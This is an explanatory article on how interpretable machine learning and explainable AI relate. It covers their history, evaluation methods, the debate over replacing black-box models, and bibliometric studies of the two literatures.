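# Interpretable machine learning and explainable AI: how their methods and evaluation relate

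## What the two fields study and where they came from

Interpretable machine learning and explainable AI (XAI) both study how people can understand computer systems that learn from data. Researchers in interpretable machine learning build systems that a person can follow directly, while XAI researchers mostly produce explanations of systems that nobody can follow. The two fields share vocabulary and some of their origins, and writers disagree about the boundary between them.

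### Models, black boxes and explanations

A model here is a formula or program that turns facts about a case, called features, into an output, such as a prediction. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs fit the known outcomes of past cases.

Suppose a lender trains a model on old loans to predict whether a new applicant will default. The model has two yes/no features: whether the applicant has high debt and whether they have missed a payment before. The lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 50%.

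| High debt | Missed payment | Predicted risk of default | Lender's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10% | Lend |
| Yes | No | 20% | Lend |
| No | Yes | 30% | Lend |
| Yes | Yes | 70% | Refuse |

Anyone with this table can see how the model reaches every output, so the model is interpretable. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints, chosen to suit the domain, that make it easier for people to understand. For tabular data with meaningful features, like the lender's, the usual constraint is sparsity, meaning few features or few rules. Sparsity is little use for photographs, because a model that used only a handful of pixels would be no easier to understand. Ordinary training minimizes average error on past cases. Interpretable training also penalizes complexity, and the designer chooses how much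 weight the penalty gets relative to accuracy.

Rudin and colleagues define a black box as a model that is either too complicated for any human to understand or proprietary. If the lender keeps its table secret, the table is a black box to applicants even though it has only four rows. If the lender switches to two thousand features and a large neural network (a model built from many layers of simple numerical units), its own staff cannot follow the model either. Publishing the model would solve the problem of secrecy but would do very little to make a complicated model understandable.

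A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. For example, an auditor who can only submit applications and watch the decisions might report that the lender refuses people who have both high debt and a missed payment. This report would be correct, and the auditor could verify it by testing all four kinds of applicant. With two thousand features, nobody can try every combination, so the report becomes an approximation. An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computes.

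Explanations also differ in scope. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes a global understanding of the model's general patterns from a local understanding of the reasons for one decision, such as the rejection of a loan application. For the lender, the whole table is a global explanation, and "you were refused because you have high debt and have missed a payment" is a local one. Some global methods report only average behaviour over a set of cases, which can hide differences between them. A missed payment adds 20 points of risk for an applicant without high debt and 50 points for one with it, so the average describes neither applicant.

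Many systems do not need to be interpretable. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the examples of ad servers and postal code sorting, where mistakes do little harm or long use has shown that the system works. They argue that interpretability is needed when designers cannot fully specify what they want from a system. A lender, for example, may want its model to be fair but have no complete definition of fairness to use in training. Examining how the model makes decisions is one way to find problems that its accuracy score would not show.

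### Expert systems and decision trees

People interpreted models long before interpretability became a research field. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) start their history in *Interpretable Machine Learning* with linear regression, which Gauss, Legendre and Quetelet used in the early nineteenth century. A linear regression multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so a reader can interpret each weight as that feature's effect.

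Accounts of explanation within AI usually begin with expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. The standard example is MYCIN, a 1970s system that helped doctors choose antimicrobial drugs. Its question answerer let the physician examine the program's reasoning as well as its advice, according to *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024). Developers of such systems had a practical reason to provide explanations, since doctors were not willing to take a diagnosis on faith, according to *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004).

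Because the rules were explicit, these programs could print a trace of the steps they had taken. That turned out to be less helpful than it sounds. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, judge that the early systems fell short of what users needed, partly because a summary of a program's inner workings is not yet a sufficient explanation. (They also found the systems too brittle for the real world, which is a separate failing.)

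A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. Rudin and colleagues credit Morgan and Sonquist with the first algorithm for learning one from data, in 1963. Quinlan's *Induction of Decision Trees* (1986) connected trees to expert systems by presenting them as a way to build knowledge-based systems from examples. An engineer could infer the rules from past cases instead of having to get them all by interviewing a specialist.

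A tree is only readable while it stays small, though. Quinlan, who helped make decision trees popular, warned in *Simplifying Decision Trees* that accurate trees often grow so complex that experts cannot understand them, and he doubted whether such opaque structures count as knowledge "no matter how well they function". The lender's model would make a tree with two questions, but a tree with two thousand would be too large for people to follow, even though it is the same kind of model.

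### Extracting simple models from networks

The other line of work began with models that nobody expected to read. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that approximates a trained neural network with a readable decision tree. TREPAN queries the network and grows the tree from its answers. Craven (1996) developed the method further in a doctoral thesis, treating the extraction as a learning problem in its own right.

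Researchers now call the resulting tree a surrogate model, meaning a simple model fitted to imitate a black box. It may look exactly like one of Quinlan's trees, but TREPAN learns from the network's outputs, while Quinlan's algorithm learns from records of what happened. Craven and Shavlik therefore reported fidelity, the extent to which the tree agrees with the network. A tree can have perfect fidelity to a network whose predictions are wrong. If the lender's network overstated the risk for some group of applicants, a good surrogate would reproduce that error, as an auditor would want.

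The name XAI has a separate origin. Van Lent and colleagues used "Explainable AI (XAI)" in 2004, and *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) credits them with the first use of the abbreviation, though Rudin and colleagues date the name to about 2016. Van Lent and colleagues' system was part of Full Spectrum Command, a computer game for training US Army company commanders. After a mission, the player could replay it, click on a soldier and pick from a menu of questions, such as what the platoon's task was and how far it had got. The program filled in the answers from a log of the mission.

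The game's soldiers followed task knowledge that people had written, not a trained black box, so this first XAI was closer to MYCIN than to TREPAN. It also shared MYCIN's limits, because it could report that a platoon had to secure a building's perimeter before the assault, but not why. The developers removed the explanations for smaller units, partly to keep players' attention on platoons and partly because those explanations revealed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. The Army evaluated the game in 2003 but did not mention the explanations in its results, so it remained unknown whether the explanations helped anyone learn.

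### DARPA's programme

The abbreviation XAI became common through DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, after interest had already begun to grow. Molnar and colleagues date the take-off to around 2015, judging by Google searches and publications that used either field's name, and DARPA began planning its programme that same year. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, presented the plan to prospective bidders in August 2016. The programme was meant for end users who depend on a system's decisions, such as analysts sifting through video or operators directing drones. They should be able to understand why the system did something, when it would fail and when to trust it.

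Gunning set out three strategies. "Deep explanation" meant altering neural networks to learn features people can understand. "Interpretable models" meant learning more structured or causal models from the start. "Model induction" meant experimenting on any model as a black box to infer an approximate, explainable model, much as TREPAN had done. The XAI programme therefore included interpretable modelling as one of its three branches. Gunning and Aha explain that DARPA chose "explainable" over "interpretable" because it wanted to achieve understanding through effective explanations, and because the team was interested in the psychology of explanation.

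Work started in May 2017, with eleven teams building systems and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation. The plan was to have users do a task under four conditions: with the new system and its explanations, with the same system and no explanations, with partial explanations, and with a conventional system that offered none. Comparing the first two conditions would show what the explanations contributed, and comparing the first and last would show whether the new system as a whole improved on the conventional one. The teams were to measure users' satisfaction, their mental model of the system, their performance on the task and whether they trusted the system appropriately.

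Turek reports in *Explainable AI (XAI)* that about 12,700 people had taken part in the programme's studies by the time it ended in 2021, about 10,800 of them without supervision. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and they helped more when the AI was wrong. The effort of reading them could also slow people down. In one study, radiologists who saw explanatory examples predicted an algorithm's answer about a collapsed lung better than they predicted the condition itself. That is a success if the aim is to understand the algorithm, but much less of one if the aim is to diagnose the patient. Turek gives these findings as takeaways without effect sizes, so they show little more than the direction of the effects.

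While DARPA's programme was still running, *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) described it as largely concerned with deep learning, and with local and post-hoc explanations in particular. This focus probably helped establish the narrower meaning of XAI, even though DARPA's own definition allowed for both kinds of work.

### Three levels of evaluation

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers mostly relied on "you'll know it when you see it" to judge whether a model was interpretable or an explanation was good. They proposed three levels of evaluation instead.

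Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with the intended users doing their real task. The lender's credit officers would decide on actual applications, some with the explanation and some without, and researchers would count how many of the model's mistakes they caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a comparison with how well officers do when another person writes the explanation. Of the three kinds of evaluation, this one gives the strongest evidence and is the most expensive.

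Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but gives them a simpler task. Volunteers with no background in credit might see an explanation of the lender's model and an applicant with high debt and no missed payment, then predict what the model will do. Or they might see a refusal and say what would need to change for the model to approve the loan. These tasks test whether the volunteers understand the model, not whether the model is right about the applicant. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, cite an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues as a good example. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, used explanations to choose the best of several text classifiers, though they were not experts in the subject of the texts.

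Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and instead measures a proxy for understanding. Researchers could count the questions in the lender's tree or check how often a surrogate agrees with the model. Marcinkevičs and Vogt describe a test of this kind by Shrikumar and colleagues, who masked the features that an explanation method had marked as important in images of handwritten digits and measured how much the classifier's accuracy fell.

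Such tests take little effort to run, but they are only as good as the proxy. For example, the rule "the lender refuses anyone who has missed a payment" would score better on brevity than the longer true rule, even though it is wrong about every applicant who has missed a payment but does not have high debt. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore think functional tests are most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model or the measure, though they also allow them for methods that are still immature. They also want the evaluation to match the claim, so if a method is said to help loan officers, it should be tested with some loan officers, or at least with people doing similar work.

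In their scheme, an evaluation should ideally depend only on the quality of the explanation, whether it is the model itself or a post-hoc account of a black-box model. The same three tests can therefore apply to both fields.

### What the names mean

Researchers use the two fields' names inconsistently. Marcinkevičs and Vogt follow Rudin in using "interpretable" for models that people can understand as they stand and "explainable" for post-hoc accounts of black boxes, but they note that many authors make no such distinction. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses "explainable" differently in the four principles of explainable AI it proposed in 2021. As *Algorithmic Governance for Explainability* (2023) lists them, the first three require a system to accompany every output with reasons that users can understand and that correctly reflect the system's process. The fourth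 requires a system to operate only under the conditions it was designed for, or when it is sufficiently confident, which is a rule about safe use more than about explanation. An interpretable model could satisfy all four, so the principles do not restrict "explainable" to post-hoc accounts.

From here on, "interpretable machine learning" means research on building models that people can understand directly, and "explainable AI" or "XAI" means research on explaining models that people cannot understand directly. Many sources draw the line elsewhere, and their titles don't reliably show where. Surveys by Molnar and colleagues and by Rudin and colleagues, published within a year of each other, both have titles that begin with "Interpretable Machine Learning". Molnar and colleagues cover LIME, which fits a small surrogate model around a single prediction, and Shapley values, which divide a prediction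 among the features. Rudin and colleagues leave out LIME and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, on the grounds that people can understand an interpretable model without them.

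## Arguments over whether they are one field or two

Rudin and colleagues regard interpretable machine learning as a separate field from XAI. Other researchers think there is only one field, that the two fields need each other, or that the important division lies elsewhere. The disagreement is partly about terminology. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still finds no consensus on how interpretability and explainability relate, and seven of the fifteen practitioners and academics interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) treated the terms as interchangeable. But each view also depends on factual claims about what models and explanations can do.

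### The case for one field

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) treat "explainable AI" and "interpretable machine learning" as the same thing. They explain that researchers don't agree on the difference, so a review that relied on it would exclude relevant work merely because of its wording.

Their notation suggests a deeper reason. Let *f* be the model that makes predictions and *e* the method that explains it. For a neural network, *e* is a separate procedure, but an interpretable model, such as the lender's four-row table, is its own explanation, so *e* = *f*. On this view, an interpretable model is a special case of an explained one, and researchers can ask of both whether the explanation is correct, complete and compact.

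Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, reach a similar position by defining XAI by its purpose. They count as XAI any technical means of making AI understandable to people, including choosing a simple model. They also note that the same kinds of explanation apply to simple models. For example, a developer can show a small decision tree in full, highlight the path that led to one prediction, or trace the other paths to see what would have changed it. Some writers go further and define interpretable machine learning as a subfield of XAI, a definition that *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) quotes from the literature.

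For a literature review, merging the fields is sensible, since missing a relevant paper is worse than reading an irrelevant one. Merging them is less helpful to someone choosing a model. Rudin and colleagues complain that in most of the combined literature, researchers take the black box as given and never ask whether an interpretable model would be equally accurate. The equation *e* = *f* also hides a difference in what researchers need to check. The lender's table is the lender's model, so nobody has to test whether they match, but researchers do have to measure whether a surrogate matches a neural network, and it may not.

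### Rudin's case for replacing black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and others making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of black boxes with explanations. By "explanation" Rudin means a surrogate model, which was the most common meaning of the word in the field at the time.

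Suppose the lender has a neural network and a readable surrogate for it. If the surrogate gives the same output as the network for every possible applicant, the lender can use the surrogate and delete the network. Otherwise, the surrogate's explanation is wrong for the applicants on whom the two differ. In Rudin's example, the surrogate agrees with the black box 90% of the time, so its explanation is wrong in one case out of ten. A person who cannot tell which cases those are has little reason to trust any of its explanations.

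Even a surrogate that always agreed with the network might reach its answers differently. Rudin illustrates this with COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race, except through its correlation with age and criminal history. A surrogate could then predict COMPAS's output fairly well from race while being wrong about how COMPAS works. Rudin would rather call such models "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

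Some of Rudin's objections are to the black box itself and would stand even if the explanation were perfect. COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, so judges have to adjust for that themselves, and it is hard to know by how much when they can't see what went into the score. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of them and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

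Rudin's alternative is a list of three rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. According to Rudin, the rules are as accurate as COMPAS. The obstacle is that it is hard to see how a company could charge for three rules that anyone can memorize.

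The argument for two separate fields is that they solve different problems. According to Rudin and colleagues, XAI starts from a complicated function and looks for a simpler one close to it, so some loss of accuracy is expected, whereas interpretable machine learning starts from the data and looks for a simple model among those that predict well. The Rashomon set is the set of all models in a given class whose error is close to the lowest attainable. When this set is large, it is more likely to contain a simple model, which would be almost as accurate as the best model in the class.

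TREPAN and Quinlan's algorithm differ in the same way. This difference is a good reason to distinguish the methods, but it doesn't show that one field is better. That depends on whether an accurate interpretable model exists for the problem. Rudin and colleagues' own principle for high-stakes decisions is to use interpretable models "if possible".

### Explanations that answer only one question

A completely faithful explanation makes the black box unnecessary only if it covers everything the black box does. Rudin's argument about faithfulness assumes that an explanation has to replace the whole model, but many explanations are meant to do less. Suppose the lender's network rejects an applicant and the lender explains, "You would have been approved if you had not missed a payment." The lender can test this by changing that one feature and running the network again. If the decision changes,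 the statement is completely faithful to the network, but it can't replace the network because it contains no information about other applicants.

The 90% example is also less damaging when someone has access to both models. The lender can run the network and the surrogate on the applicant and check whether they give the same prediction. They could still do so for different reasons, so the COMPAS problem remains.

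A partial explanation can also be true but nearly useless. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In Rudin's example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph look essentially the same, so neither explains why the network would choose one label over the other. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which makes much the same case against black boxes, concedes that a map can still reveal that the network used the wrong part of the picture, when the highlighted region is nowhere near the object.

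Several philosophers defend explanations that are not strictly true. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that the tools people use to understand a model need not be entirely faithful to it. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares post-hoc explanations to scientific models, which idealize and still help people understand the world. A physicist who ignores friction usually knows when friction matters. The paper therefore argues that users should stay aware of where an explanation departs from the model, which Rudin says they can't know.

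*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues more modestly that a faithful description of a reliable model can give people a grasp of which features matter and how they are connected, but not the stronger understanding of why things are so. Liao and Varshney add that the purpose matters, since approximate rules may be enough to predict what a model will do next, while diagnosing a fault may require the actual chain of causes.

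These replies are convincing for approximations whose limits have been measured, but much less so for explanations that merely look reasonable. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) acknowledges the critics' evidence on this point, including a study by Adebayo and colleagues in which explanation methods produced intuitively reassuring results for untrained models.

### Explaining interpretable models

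If each approach has faults, researchers can use both on the same model. Leblanc (2023) argues in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* that researchers wrongly treat the two as substitutes, so some explain black boxes while others build interpretable models and ignore explanation tools.

Leblanc's most persuasive point is that reading a readable model doesn't reveal everything about it. For example, the four small datasets in Anscombe's quartet produce approximately the same regression line, but plotting the points shows that the datasets are very different, which nobody could tell from the line alone.

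The lender's table has the same limitation. It gives a 70% risk for applicants with high debt and a missed payment, but not the number of past loans behind that figure. Suppose there were only ten, and seven were recorded as defaults. If the lender found that four of those defaults were clerical errors and deleted them, the estimate would fall to three out of six, or 50%, and the lender would start approving these applicants. A method that measures the influence of individual training cases would reveal this sensitivity, which can't be seen by reading the table.

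Leblanc also lists counterfactuals, feature importance and adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool the model) among the things a model does not display. This claim is weaker for very small models. Anyone can find a counterfactual in the lender's table by looking at the next row, though with thirty rules it would be harder and a program would help.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, go further and argue that interpretable models must be explained whenever people want a minimal reason for a prediction. Suppose the lender writes its table as a decision tree that asks about debt first and missed payments second. An applicant with high debt and no missed payment follows the path "high debt, no missed payment, lend". The lender approves everyone who has not missed a payment, so that fact alone is sufficient for approval. Although the tree is easy to read, someone who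 takes the path as the explanation would wrongly think that high debt was part of the reason.

Leblanc argues that interpretable models also benefit explanation methods, because people can check an explanation against a model they can read. A readable model may also allow exact calculations where a complicated one would require a shortcut. TreeSHAP, a fast method for computing Shapley values in tree models, can give a non-zero share to features that have no influence on the prediction. With a small enough model, people could notice this or avoid the shortcut. Leblanc also cites evidence that different measures of feature importance disagree less as the number of features falls.

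Rudin and colleagues could accept much of this without giving up their position. They object to using explanations as an excuse to keep a black box, and an influence calculation on a four-row table doesn't do that. They do deny that interpretable models need SHAP or LIME, but that is a narrower disagreement about particular tools. Leblanc's position paper ends with a call for experiments on whether models that are both interpretable and explained are more robust, fair or private.

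### Different meanings and different audiences

So far the dispute has assumed that people can tell an interpretable model from a black box. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, objects that "interpretable" has no single meaning, and separates three things that people may have in mind when they call a model transparent:

- Simulatability: a person can take in the whole model and work through its calculation in a reasonable time.
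- Decomposability: each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure, for example by proving that it will settle on a unique solution.

A linear model usually has the third property, but it loses the first if it has thousands of features and the second if engineers have built its features from complicated combinations of variables. A very deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even weights that seem intuitive can be misleading. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Lipton also warns that developers who optimize post-hoc explanations to satisfy people may end up with plausible but false ones.

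Rudin and colleagues agree that interpretability has no single definition. They compare it to predictive performance, which researchers also measure differently in different domains. That is a fair answer to the charge that the concept is meaningless, but it leaves the border between the two kinds of model vague, and Rudin describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones. The difference between constraining a model before training and describing it afterwards remains reasonably clear.

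Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, call the division of models into interpretable ones and black boxes a fallacy, and say that a model with as few as ten parameters can be difficult to analyse. They instead divide explanations by audience, using the names RED and BLUE from the attacking and defending teams in computer security.

| | RED | BLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Developers and researchers | Customers, patients and other lay users |
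| Purpose | Studying data, exploring and debugging models | Responsibility, legal duties, trust and ethics |
| When people use it | Mostly during training | Mostly after deployment |
| Main requirement | Faithful and actionable | Simple and easy to understand |

Biecek and Samek use this division to answer Rudin. They say that Rudin's criticism concerns BLUE aims, where an explanation may lend a bad model false authority, and that developers should use RED methods on every model, especially in high-stakes settings. The first claim overlooks part of Rudin's paper, which explicitly covers troubleshooting as well as high-stakes decisions and warns that anyone who debugs a black box through a surrogate has two models to debug. A developer who trusts an unfaithful explanation may fix the wrong thing. The division also doesn't sort the methods cleanly, since Biecek and Samek place SHAP in a "purple"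 overlap. It does help explain why they object when reviewers demand user studies of tools that only developers will see.

A similar contrast separates machine learning from human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computer systems. Liao and Varshney argue that explainability depends on both the model and the person receiving the explanation, and that technical researchers too often rely on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. In *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2021) apply this criticism to both simple models and post-hoc explanations.

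Wortman Vaughan and Wallach have some evidence that people have similar problems with interpretable models and post-hoc explanations. With colleagues, they watched data scientists use tools for SHAP and for generalized additive models, which add up separate functions of single features and which researchers usually class as interpretable. Participants often misused and over-trusted the tools, and few could accurately describe the tools' charts. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach conclude that the subject should be a joint effort between machine learning and human-computer interaction that starts from what particular people need to do, rather than a branch of machine learning.

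In *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, Pinto and Paquette (2024) think that technical and HCI researchers partly talk past each other because they have different audiences in mind. Technical researchers stress faithfulness because they are thinking of engineers, while HCI researchers focus on everyone else and so stress intelligibility. An explanation can have one quality without the other, but Pinto and Paquette argue that it needs enough of both to be useful. They apply this to interpretable models too, since even the weights of a linear regression must be presented in some way before a user can understand them.

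### Where the facts matter

Evidence could settle some of the disagreement that definitions will not. The case for replacing black boxes is strongest where an interpretable model is just as accurate. Rudin had not come across a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box, whereas *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found a small but real loss of accuracy with an interpretable model on its data. Where the interpretable model is less accurate, explaining the black box becomes a serious alternative.

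Rudin's central objection is much weaker if post-hoc explanations are seldom unfaithful to the model, or if users can detect the ones that are. But if unfaithful explanations are common and go unnoticed, they will harm developers and applicants alike, and dividing explanations by audience won't help.

Researchers also cannot assume that people understand a model because its form is simple. If credit officers can predict the decisions of a neural network that comes with explanations as well as those of a short rule list, the rule list's advantage must come from something else, such as the certainty that the rules are the model itself. Understanding a model may not be enough to improve decisions, either, since officers might understand the lender's model perfectly and still approve the same bad loans as before.

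## What publication records show about the overlap

If interpretable machine learning and XAI are separate fields, their papers should mostly use different words, cite different earlier work and have different authors. Studies that count keywords and map citations across thousands of papers allow only a partial test of this, because nearly all of them examined the combined literature without looking for a boundary inside it.

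### Words and citations as evidence

Two papers can be close because they use the same terms or because they cite the same works. Aria, Cuccurullo and Spano (2026), in *Multiplex coupling*, measure both kinds of closeness on the same set of papers. They use "convergence" for papers that share a topic but cite different works. For example, a paper that fits a short rule list to loan records and a paper that explains a lender's neural network may both mention "interpretability" and "credit", but the first cites work on decision trees and the second cites work on neural networks. They call the opposite case "branching", as when two papers cite the same explanation method but one applies it to loans and the other to brain scans.

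A keyword count would group the two loan papers together, while a citation map would separate them. Aria and colleagues cite earlier comparisons that found little overlap between word-based and citation-based groupings of the same papers.

A citation also doesn't record why an author made it. Someone who builds rule lists may cite LIME only to criticize it, so frequent citation between two groups may reflect disagreement rather than shared methods.

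### Counting the names

The terms "interpretable machine learning" and "explainable AI" have both become much more common. For *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for several phrases.

| Search phrase | Publications in an earlier year | Publications in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| "Explainable artificial intelligence" | 22 (2018) | 1,963 |
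| "Interpretable machine learning" | 4 (2014) | 960 |
| "Interpretable artificial intelligence" | 12 (2020) | 64 |
| "Mechanistic interpretability" | 3 (2022) | 23 |

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka conclude that work on interpretable AI is only a fraction of the total, but the size of that fraction depends heavily on which phrase is counted. In 2024, "explainable artificial intelligence" had about 31 times as many publications as "interpretable artificial intelligence" but only about twice as many as "interpretable machine learning".

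The larger problem is that the terms "interpretable" and "explainable" don't reliably identify the kind of work a paper describes. Leblanc compared yearly counts of computer science preprints that used either term or its variants, and suggested that researchers were neglecting interpretable models in favour of explaining black boxes. But Leblanc warns that authors often write "interpretability" when they mean post-hoc explanation. If so, the count for "interpretable" includes many papers on explaining black boxes, and the neglect could be worse than the counts indicate.

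*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) is subtitled an overview of the "interpretability of machine learning", though most of the methods it reviews explain deep neural networks after training. It notes that other researchers have used "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, but it defines them differently. A description is interpretable if people can understand it, while explainability also requires completeness, meaning that the description is accurate enough to anticipate the system's behaviour. Every explainable model is therefore interpretable, but not the reverse. Rudin would not accept these definitions.

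Mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to identify the parts and computations inside a neural network that produce its behaviour, causes the same trouble. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka classify it as post-hoc because the network has already been trained, yet a search for "interpretability" would find it. They also had trouble finding the right papers, because some researchers do this kind of work without using the name, and in medical databases the phrase mostly brought up studies of biological mechanisms.

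Interviews suggest that the confusion goes beyond careless writing. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* reports interviews with fifteen people, seven of whom treated the two terms as interchangeable. Ten associated explainability with the reasons for a model's output, whatever goes on inside the model, and ten associated interpretability with understanding its inner workings. This second idea is closer to mechanistic interpretability than to Rudin's models of restricted form. Usage varied more among the academics than among the practitioners. The researchers contacted 94 people, of whom only 14 were interested in taking part, and found the fifteenth participant through a referral. The sample is too small to show how common each usage is, but the interviews show that experienced people disagree about what the terms mean.

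### An early citation map

Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems*, mapped research on explanation up to about 2017. They chose 104 papers from their own knowledge, found 261 more by keyword search and removed the irrelevant ones, which left 289 core papers. They then collected 12,412 papers that cited these. On their map, two core papers are close together when many later papers cite both.

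Abdul and colleagues merged interpretable modelling and post-hoc explanation in their map, so it can't show whether the two were separate. They drew the boundaries between clusters by eye and combined "Interpretable Machine Learning" with "Classifier Explainers" because both had roots in machine learning. The resulting community includes generalized additive models and Bayesian rule lists as well as LIME. An automatic clustering method gave largely the same groups, but it was used to check the whole map rather than this merger specifically.

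Still, Abdul and colleagues noticed a division within the merged community. The older methods for explaining classifiers had closer ties to expert systems than to the new work on interpretable machine learning. Rule extraction, which turns trained neural networks into readable rules much as TREPAN turned them into decision trees, was still active but isolated. They could not tell whether newer researchers had different problems, had better techniques or had simply neglected the earlier work.

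They also found a gap between machine learning and human-computer interaction. Researchers who worked on explanations for consumer systems, such as recommenders and smart homes, strongly emphasized testing with users, while those in interpretable machine learning appeared to rely mainly on standard datasets. This difference in evaluation separates two research communities, but it does not match the distinction between interpretable models and post-hoc explanations.

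### XAI-Scholar

Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, assembled a larger collection called XAI-Scholar in December 2022. The first step was a search for papers whose title and abstract matched at least two phrases from a list. The list included "xai" and "feature attribution" but also "interpretable machine learning" and "interpretable model", so the collection combines the two fields from the start. Jacovi then added papers from existing reading lists and from the citations of papers already found. (The paper gives the total as both 5,199 and 5,119, but the steps add up to 5,199.)

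Jacovi compared academic disciplines. Computer scientists in the collection cited its psychology papers more often than psychologists cited its computer science papers, while the reverse was true for medicine. Papers whose authors came from at least two disciplines made up a growing share of the collection. Jacovi assigned each author to the discipline in which most of their papers appeared, so the comparison doesn't distinguish computer scientists who build rule lists from those who develop saliency maps.

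Of the ten computer science papers that computer scientists in the collection cited most, eight present post-hoc methods for explaining or visualizing models, and the papers on LIME and SHAP rank highest. The other two are Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper on evaluation and a review of what social scientists know about explanation. None of the ten presents a way to build an interpretable model.

The equivalent list for mathematics is more mixed, with several post-hoc methods alongside the lasso, which fits linear models that use few features, and a method for combining simple rules. This fits the idea that interpretable modelling has stronger roots in statistics, but the evidence is thin. Even the LIME paper received only 1.4% of the citations counted in its list, and Jacovi warns that the collection is skewed towards computer science, influential papers and authors who use the expected keywords.

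### Citations between research areas

Cunningham and Greene (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*, started from XAI-Scholar and added every paper that cited, or was cited by, more than one paper in it. The resulting network has 306,668 citations among 20,604 papers, the oldest from 1889. An algorithm grouped papers densely linked by citations into research areas, without using their text. They then used the text to label each area with its most distinctive words.

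To measure the connection between two areas, they divide the actual citations by the possible ones:

*p*(A, B) = citations from papers in A to papers in B ÷ (papers in A × papers in B)

If area A has 50 papers and area B has 100, there are 5,000 possible citations from A to B. If A's papers make 100 of them, the probability that a given paper in A cites a given paper in B is 2%.

Cunningham and Greene call an area a knowledge silo if its probabilities with all other areas have a very low sum. The five most isolated areas concerned feature selection, predicting clicks on adverts, greenhouse gas emissions from soil, diagnosing COVID-19 from chest images, and clinical prediction models. Isolation may cause practical problems. Cunningham and Greene point to a review of COVID-19 imaging systems by Roberts and colleagues, who found methodological flaws throughout and no system fit for clinical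 use.

The measure makes large areas look isolated, because a paper can cite only a limited number of others. If area B grew to 200 papers and A's papers still cited it 100 times, the probability would fall to 1%. Feature selection ranked as the most isolated area, yet it had 255 papers and citation links with 188 other areas.

A knowledge gap, unlike a silo, is a pair of areas that cite each other much less than expected. Cunningham and Greene predicted the probability of citation between each pair from the similarity of the two areas' text and of their links to the rest of the network, then looked for pairs that cited each other far less than predicted. The largest gaps mostly separated methods from possible applications, such as counterfactual explanations from computer vision. Others separated applied areas with similar subjects, such as two groups working on medical images.

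No gap in their published list clearly separates interpretable models from post-hoc methods. The closest are the gaps between visual analytics and two other areas, one with "comprehensibility" among its label words and one on fuzzy logic, where models often consist of if-then rules. A few label words are not enough to tell whether the papers in those two areas build interpretable models. The list also covers only the five largest gaps for each of four areas, so it could omit a smaller gap between the two fields. And if the algorithm put both kinds of work into the same area, as Abdul and colleagues did by hand, the list would not show a division inside that area.

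Cunningham and Greene name interpretable machine learning, statistics and cognitive science among the foundations of XAI, but found that papers in recent research areas cite these foundations only to a limited extent. Recent computer vision work, for example, relied more on newer topics. However, this finding compares old papers with new ones. Researchers in many fields mostly cite recent work, and new research on interpretable models may have moved away from the same foundations.

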